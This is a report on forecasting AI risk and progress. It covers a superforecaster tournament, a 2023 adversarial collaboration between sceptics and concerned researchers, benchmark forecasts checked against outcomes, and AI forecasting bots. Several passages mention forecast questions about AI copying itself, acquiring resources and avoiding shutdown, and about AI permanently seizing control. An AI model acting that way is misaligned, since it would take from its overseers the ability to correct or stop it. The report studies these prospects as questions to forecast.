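Some participants had more practical explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", and they thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another kept wanting to set up calls, because no discussion in a comment thread had ever changed their mind. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made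 people stubborn.

Readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the case for AI risk made well. Peter McCluskey, a participant who thought people were underestimating AI, admitted afterwards that he had been "unprepared to explain" why.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The follow-up was designed to answer these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration with 22 people in April and May 2023. In such a project, each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

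The 11 "sceptical" participants were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected them to put that chance above 10%.

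For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a moderated forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and find cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these one-hour calls. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

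The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
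| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so whether they moved towards the concerned group depends on which average is used.

Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to pay attention to AI. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three cited the policy response. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

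### Effort and understanding

Rosenberg and colleagues consider several explanations for the remaining gap. Lack of effort is one of the weaker ones, since participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each. The sceptics, who worked longest, changed their forecasts by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

There is also moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other. After the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each position. The concerned group correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. For the concerned position, the sceptics listed the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of controlling AI systems and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

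A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an important omission from the sceptics' list. The concerned group's list began with the claim that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive. A participant known as Teshi called this "default-failure" reasoning and the sceptics' approach "default-success" reasoning. People who reason in these two ways can agree about every step and still reach opposite conclusions, because each side multiplies the probabilities of steps that the other assumes will happen.

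So the sceptics could repeat most of the concerned group's arguments but may have missed the assumption that connected them. Three of the 11 concerned participants complained that the sceptics had misunderstood them, and one sceptic made the same complaint about the concerned group.

### The search for a crux

If the two sides disagreed about catastrophe because they expected different things by 2030, events would partly settle their argument within a few years. To test this, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for about an hour's work on each of four. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes".

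The forecasts about capabilities are useful in their own right.

| By 2030 | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI reaches a milestone in forecasting | 33% | 19% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% |
| The computing needed for a top result falls a hundredfold within one month | 15% | 2% |
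| Unasked, an AI writes software better than itself at writing AI, and deploys it | 10% | 2% |
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |

The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about coding and twice as optimistic about mathematics. The two groups differed most over robots, sudden gains in efficiency and AI acting on its own. People can therefore doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and still expect it to improve quickly. Organisers can't get a range of views on benchmark scores just by inviting people with different views on risk.

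The question about independent testers was the best crux. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this with the "value of discrimination", which is how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer. They compared all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The pair with the median result was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both pseudonyms).

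| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, while a "no" would bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a 22.2% chance of "yes". Weighting the gap after each answer by its probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than now. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

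Even this small reduction depends on whose probability is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible future forecasts average to the current one. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The question is therefore a crux for this pair only to the extent that Yael overestimates how soon AI will show these abilities.

Mathematically, no single question could have closed most of the gap. To be consistent, someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of later raising that forecast to 1%. If a likely event would make them very worried, they should already be more worried now. Several events together could have a larger effect, but the organisers didn't ask how people would respond to combinations.

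Most of the other candidate questions were worse. Six wouldn't have changed the median forecast of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% and whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps. Many participants didn't think 4% growth would be very surprising, or that they would learn much about AI from it.

Each group would learn most from the views of people like themselves. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the concerned group would learn most from whether well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers could be expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%, because the median sceptic would not change their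 estimate in response.

These conditional forecasts are unreliable. For one question, participants considered a scenario with two separate events in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned participants' median chance of catastrophe given this scenario was 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast of 25%, though one person still said 90% and another said 6%. Concerned participants also mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but some then changed them because of politicians' attention to AI.

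### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' answers were closer when the organisers asked about a much longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being.

| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes from AI | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
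| At any time in the period | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than the fourth because each is a separate median.)

The sceptics thus expected many of the same harms as the concerned participants, but later. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

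The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The remaining 5% of tasks might be the hardest and most important, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. Societies might decide against using powerful AI widely. The sceptics thought this had a 20% chance of happening by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The two sides seem to disagree about capability. Both expected AI to match people at most mental work this century, but they disagreed about how long it would then take AI to become far better than people at everything. The organisers later said they wished they had asked about AI that capable. Without such a question, nobody can tell how much of the 405-year gap is about technology and how much is about what people will allow AI to do.

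The agreement about the next thousand years may also mean less than it seems to. No one has shown skill at forecasting as far ahead as 3023, and many participants stressed how unsure they were. Two groups can give probabilities of 40% and 30% while imagining very different disasters.

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of predictions usually fail, whereas the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would go extinct, and the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something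 much smarter.

In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave high forecasts for AI risk also tended to give high forecasts for biological and nuclear risks. This is some evidence that their disagreement with other participants wasn't only about AI. But the correlation could have other causes, such as some people being more reluctant than others to write down very small numbers.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that researchers can't call trust in theoretical arguments a worldview until they know whether the concerned group applies it to other subjects. If the group trusts such arguments only about AI, it may be making an exception for a conclusion it already believes. Another commenter thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects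 no break can point to the past. A similar project on a different subject could help distinguish these explanations, and the institute lists one among its ideas for future work.

### Objections to the people and the questions

Critics have argued that the 2023 results are weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments for AI risk are, because the organisers chose sceptics who had already rejected them. One concerned participant pointed out that failing to convince such people is different from failing to convince superforecasters picked at random. A sceptical participant replied that the sceptics could still have raised their forecasts by a few points if the discussion had exposed flaws in their reasoning. Another commenter added that the 2022 superforecasters hadn't been chosen for their views, and that the experts hadn't persuaded them either.

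Both replies are somewhat persuasive, but neither study fairly tested the arguments on open-minded people. The tournament had a broader group of superforecasters but spread their attention over dozens of questions. The collaboration recruited people because they disagreed, though it did give them time to concentrate. A better test would recruit superforecasters without regard to their views on AI and give them 80 hours, as the collaboration did.

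The experts were an unusual group too. About 42% of those in the tournament had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers of the 2023 project began looking for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study. That was a sensible way to find capable advocates of one position, but the concerned group's median forecast doesn't necessarily represent the view of AI experts in general.

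Incentives are harder to fix. The 2023 participants received an hourly wage, and no prize for accuracy could depend on what happens in 2100. Early results are also of little help in judging long-range forecasts, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament and beliefs about existential risk.

The definition of catastrophe also drew criticism. One commenter thought it covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers they would call existential catastrophes. In many of their scenarios, AI systems seize control permanently while the economy grows and millions of people stay alive. The organisers replied that they had struggled to write resolution criteria for a permanent loss of control, and that some prominent concerned advisers had accepted the narrower version. They had also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than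 60% of humanity within five years, which covers disasters that leave some survivors but not a takeover in which most people live. The medians on that question were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

### Whether the debates failed

Neither study had a control group that made the same forecasts without discussion, so their results are not enough to conclude that debate doesn't work. News about GPT-4 could have produced most of the movement in 2023, or it could have hidden an effect of the discussion by pushing some people the other way. With only 11 people on each side, the researchers would have had trouble separating the effects of the news and the discussion even if they had kept some participants out of the discussion.

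The studies show that weeks of serious argument can leave a very large disagreement about catastrophe almost unchanged. That is weaker evidence about capability forecasts, where a colleague can correct someone who has the wrong benchmark record or has overlooked a new model. There is no such record for human extinction, and participants mostly heard new arguments about facts that both sides already knew. The superforecasters' dates for advanced AI did converge in 2022, although nobody yet knows whether they moved in the right direction.

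The collaboration also aimed to do more than change people's minds. It made it much less likely that the sceptics expected AI progress to stall or hadn't understood the arguments, both of which were reasonable guesses before 2023. It also showed that economic growth is a poor thing to argue about. Ten participants thought that world output growing by more than 15% in a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four expected no effect. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

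This kind of result seems to be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. The projects took more work at the start than ordinary collaborations, but personal conflicts were generally minor. All 29 scholars had completed a project, though, so the study can't show how often opponents give up or fall out before finishing.

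There still seem to be no comparable debates on AI capabilities or on how much AI will speed up AI research. LEAP has surveyed its panel about AI research but doesn't hold debates. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested running future collaborations with smaller groups that work well together, meet in person and have researchers to look things up for them. That would be expensive, and moderating is already a large part of the work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examine whether language models could do some of the moderating by organising information, structuring the debate and proposing experiments. Their test case was a dispute in psychology.

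The 2023 questions would be a good starting point for a debate about capabilities. The two groups differed by a factor of four on robots, more than seven on sudden efficiency gains and 25 on whether testers would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants could break these into smaller questions that resolve within a year, so that they learn who was right while they still remember their reasons. One such question could be whether a model can complete a particular step of copying itself in a test environment.

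## Forecasts checked against what AI systems did

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on it over the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the combined forecast for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the actual score was 50.3%.

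The same forecasters expected 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their forecasts, where they had put almost no probability. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, and somewhat slower only on a test of recognizing images altered to fool the system.

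Bad luck explains a little of the MATH error. The 50.3% score came out on the day the question resolved, so the forecasts would have looked much better if it had come out slightly later. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software with no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score over 50.3% even by then.

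Some forecasters did much better the next year. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

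One commenter who took part in the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before it became public. Panels on AI will often lose their best-informed members for this reason.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute averaged the forecasts for this result and the three benchmark results described in the first section. The average probability was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

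The four outcomes aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If an olympiad gold almost guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four was close to 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts did better under either assumption, but the four results are closer to one observation than to four.

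Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Forecasts about climate technology may help explain why experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters came closer because of the same caution that had made them less accurate on AI.

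The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Neither the median nor the individual forecasters beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. There was only weak evidence that the median beat a formula that assumed no change, and individual forecasters didn't beat that formula either.

The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have forecast MATH scores very badly. The tournament gives organisers a good reason to compare their panel with a trend line, but it doesn't show that trend lines work for AI benchmarks.

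### One-year forecasts from the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest's respondents made their forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year in advance. Some answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model and others afterwards, so the table gives two starting values where the announcement changed the record.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
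|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline is 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
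| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

These forecasts are much better than the ones from 2021, but the FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the o3 announcement and around 10% too high afterwards, so pooling the two groups gave almost exactly the right answer.

The rationales suggest two reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some forecasters said the tasks looked hard but did not check how fast scores were rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

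OSWorld forecasters disagreed about what the benchmark required. Those with high forecasts saw engineering problems that more effort would fix, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on interpreting images of a screen, which language models were bad at. In fact, a model could do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, though few people probably knew that at the time.

Even setting aside the outdated baseline, many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. These respondents underestimated commercial growth by about half, even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone.

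The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give. On the last of the three ratings, many forecasters argued that models wouldn't help experts invent new kinds of threat. But a model could also get the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which they didn't expect either.

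About 77% of all the 80% ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. The figure may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upwards after publishing its analysis. Seven outcomes are too few to show whether the crowd is well calibrated, however many people forecast them. Everyone who answers a question faces the same outcome, so a single surprise can fall outside many forecasters' ranges at once, as it did on revenue.

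### LEAP forecasts that AI has already overtaken

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026. LEAP's median expert had expected 75% by the end of 2030, more than four years later, and the typical expert gave only about a one-in-four chance of more than 93%.

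Some of that rise may come from the June 2026 correction of the benchmark, so LEAP's official figure, which depends on the old version, could be lower. The correction is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because AI had already reached 40% on the old version by the end of 2025, well above the experts' median forecast of 31%.

The pattern was similar on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

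However, a list of overtaken forecasts is biased toward forecasts that were too low. Events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nobody can be sure that one was too high until 2030. LEAP's experts may have been far too optimistic about driverless cars or drug discovery, but those errors can't appear on the list yet. A fairer test would take every question due on a given date and count the errors in both directions.

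Todd says that on one question due at the end of 2025, most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had shown its panelists a baseline of 2%, which the researchers later revised to 4.1%. Panelists who started from 2% and forecast 4% expected use to double, but it rose by about 40% from the revised baseline. They may have overestimated how fast use would grow, even though their forecast for the level of use was too low.

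### The Millennium Prize Problems

The most striking miss so far concerns whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their median forecasts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, the top quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

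AI solved the first of these problems within a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had written its results in full in the proof-checking language Lean.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language.

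The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof, is the primary source for the proof's correctness. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Several separately written programs checked the proof itself.

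An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so this result alone can't show that the experts were badly calibrated. One solution bears on the forecasts for all three dates, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate misses. The official award takes at least two years, so panelists who gave low forecasts because they were waiting for it could still be right about 2027.

Other forecasts were further off. Todd cites the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions that already have answers and its ability to have new insights, which was reasonable in 2025.

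### Extending a trend in points or in log-odds

Todd thinks one of his mistakes was treating equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems a model can solve, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases it by only a fifth.

A score of 60% cannot double, so counting doublings doesn't work for high scores. Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the share of problems solved, the log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale, moving from 90% to 95%, which halves the failures, is about as large a step as moving from 2% to 4%.

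The choice of scale matters a great deal for FrontierMath, where the best score went from 2% to about 40% in a year.

| | Start | One year later | Same gain again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2% | 40% (a gain of 38 points) | 78% |
| Log-odds | −3.89 | −0.41 (a gain of 3.49) | 3.08, or about 96% |

Nine months into the following year, the best score was 94%. Adding three-quarters of a year's gain would have predicted about 69% if the gain was measured in percentage points and 90% if it was measured in log-odds, so the log-odds forecast was far more accurate in this case.

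This illustration uses two data points and was made after the result was known, and it is easy to choose two others that make the method look bad. Someone who measured progress from LEAP's baseline of 19% in April 2025 to the end of the year, and extended that trend for nine months, would have forecast about 70% if they extended it in log-odds or 65% in percentage points, both far below 94%.

MATH is a counterexample in the other direction, since extrapolating from its first-year gain overestimates the next year's score. The best score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. Repeating that gain would give about 93% for June 2023 if it is measured in log-odds, or 94% if it is measured in percentage points. Steinhardt reports 69.6% for that date. A single breakthrough produced most of the first year's rise, and nothing as large followed the next year.

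A forecaster could reasonably use log-odds to avoid impossible scores and to notice how quickly a benchmark can go from 40% to 90%. But they would still have to estimate how long the recent pace will last, and a panel will probably disagree mostly about that.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Measuring progress on the wrong scale can't explain why forecasters underestimated revenue or gave AI such a low chance of winning an olympiad gold. They also seem to have updated too slowly. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%. The model Minerva had recently raised the record to 50%, which many superforecasters apparently hadn't taken into account. The experts may have done better simply because they knew about Minerva's result.

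Todd describes a less obvious form of slow updating. In early 2025, AI capabilities seemed to be improving faster than before, but he didn't know whether this would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible compromise, but the faster trend continued, and by his own count about half of the figures he published in early 2025 were too low.

Even forecasters known for expecting rapid progress have shortened their timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. About three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. The group now estimates that this has happened at Anthropic. The estimate is uncertain because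 it relies on METR's estimate of how fast the company is progressing, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. But the group gave it enough weight to move its forecasts for AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Its most optimistic member had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029.

Consistent forecasters can't predict which way they will next revise their forecasts, so those who have had to revise in the same direction several years in a row may be giving new evidence too little weight.

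Reacting more strongly to new results doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. After o3, AI Digest respondents raised their FrontierMath forecasts slightly too far. An Epoch AI researcher who wrote the analysis overshot by more, expecting a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year.

Forecasters may also have borrowed base rates from fields that move more slowly. A superforecaster who learned on geopolitical questions will have seen the status quo hold most of the time, and mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. Neither record is much help in predicting what happens once AI can also work on mathematical problems. One commenter on Steinhardt's first analysis suggested looking at how scores on earlier AI benchmarks changed soon after their release. On a language test called LAMBADA, for example, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought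 forecasters should have given a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was hindsight.

However, it is hard to choose the right comparison before the result is known. The tournament's participants didn't rely on slow base rates for everything. They expected green hydrogen to get cheaper faster than it did, so assuming that technology always beats the forecasts would have been a poor rule.

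### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Combining forecasts removes errors only if they differ from person to person. Suppose each of 100 panelists forecasts a score 10 points too low for a reason they all share, and also makes an individual error with a standard deviation of 12 points. A typical panelist's error (the square root of the average squared error) is 15.6 points. The typical error of the panel's average forecast is 10.1 points. Adding 9,900 people with the same shared error reduces that only to 10.0.

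Real panels seem to have errors of this kind. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the middle half of LEAP's experts gave central estimates between 27.3% and 37.5%, and more than three-quarters of all the experts' estimates were below the outcome. The median was therefore too low, and most ways of weighting the panel equally by profession would also have been wrong. Both groups in the 2022 tournament also gave forecasts that were too low on all four AI results.

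Organisers who correct the panel's forecast by adding its last error may overcorrect. On MATH, someone who expected the surprise of 2022 to repeat would have forecast far too high a score for 2023. It is probably safer to widen the pooled range, especially upwards, and to report the most optimistic panelists' forecasts separately.

Organisers should be wary of favouring those panelists, though. Todd finds that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that things they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months. He also cites an estimate that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. But people who always predict fast progress will look skilled during a period of fast progress, so their record will be more informative once it includes a slowdown.

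### When forecasters expected too much

Some of the clearest overestimates came from the forecasters who should have been least likely to underestimate progress. The AI Digest's respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88%, but the best model reached 80.9%. They had plausible reasons to expect a high score, since companies were working hard on this benchmark, reasoning models suited its tasks, and scores often rise quickly through the middle of the range.

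Epoch AI accepts all of these arguments and doesn't know why the score fell short. Probably only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are flawed, and the models Epoch AI has tested had together solved 87% of the benchmark. Single models may still have been unreliable on some problems, or the difference may have been due to chance.

The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual figure of 0.625%. Some of those who forecast more than 5% thought job losses and fears about AI safety would become major public issues within the year. Epoch AI suspects that many others just chose a round number. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much attention others pay to it.

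Todd says that he and most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Assuming that higher benchmark scores would quickly change the whole economy would have been a worse mistake than underestimating the scores.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Early results from the 2022 tournament didn't help organisers decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

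Part of the reason may be that 38 questions measure skill poorly, and a noisy measure makes real relationships look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would show up as about 0.2. The data therefore can't rule out a modest relationship, but they don't support anyone's claim that the best forecasters share their views.

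The AI Digest survey produced a similar result over one year. People who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39). Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about 2040 if one thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes human workers useful. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether accuracy over five to eight years is a better guide.

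Forecasts can still be accurate across many subjects. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a PNAS study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, events that these platforms gave a p% chance happened about p% of the time, and the same was broadly true in many of the twelve subject areas. The researchers also found systematic over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas.

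Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still have large errors in a field that makes up a small share of the questions. Suppose a million questions all have a forecast of 20%, and 10,000 of them are about AI. If half of the AI events happen and the other forecasts are perfectly calibrated, 20.3% of all the events happen. A calibration chart of all the questions would look almost perfect, even though the AI events happened two and a half times as often as forecast.

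## AI systems as forecasters on the panel

Organisers can now put their questions to AI systems as well as people. Most of these systems are general-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, running inside a scaffold. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a scaffold as a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process.

### How a language model makes a forecast

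Metaculus runs simple bots as a baseline and gives them a prompt with the question, its resolution criteria, the current date and a summary of recent news. The prompt includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. The model then gives a probability.

AI forecasters depend heavily on search, because the text a model learned from is already months old. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of its own and others' research, cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. Models can also give a different answer each time, so developers run them repeatedly, often alongside models from other companies, and combine the results. In a late 2025 survey of bot makers, 86% of the prize-winners did this.

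Some developers also recalibrate the combined forecast. If events that a bot rated 80% likely have happened only 70% of the time, a program can lower the bot's future 80% forecasts to 70%. Recalibration improved the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions in two Metaculus tournaments by 0.016.

A system from the company Cassi AI has more stages. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

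The Metaculus prompt also includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice for most questions about the news, but the same habit seems to have made superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress too low. An organiser who uses the prompt for questions about AI progress may get forecasts that are too low for the same reason.

### ForecastBench

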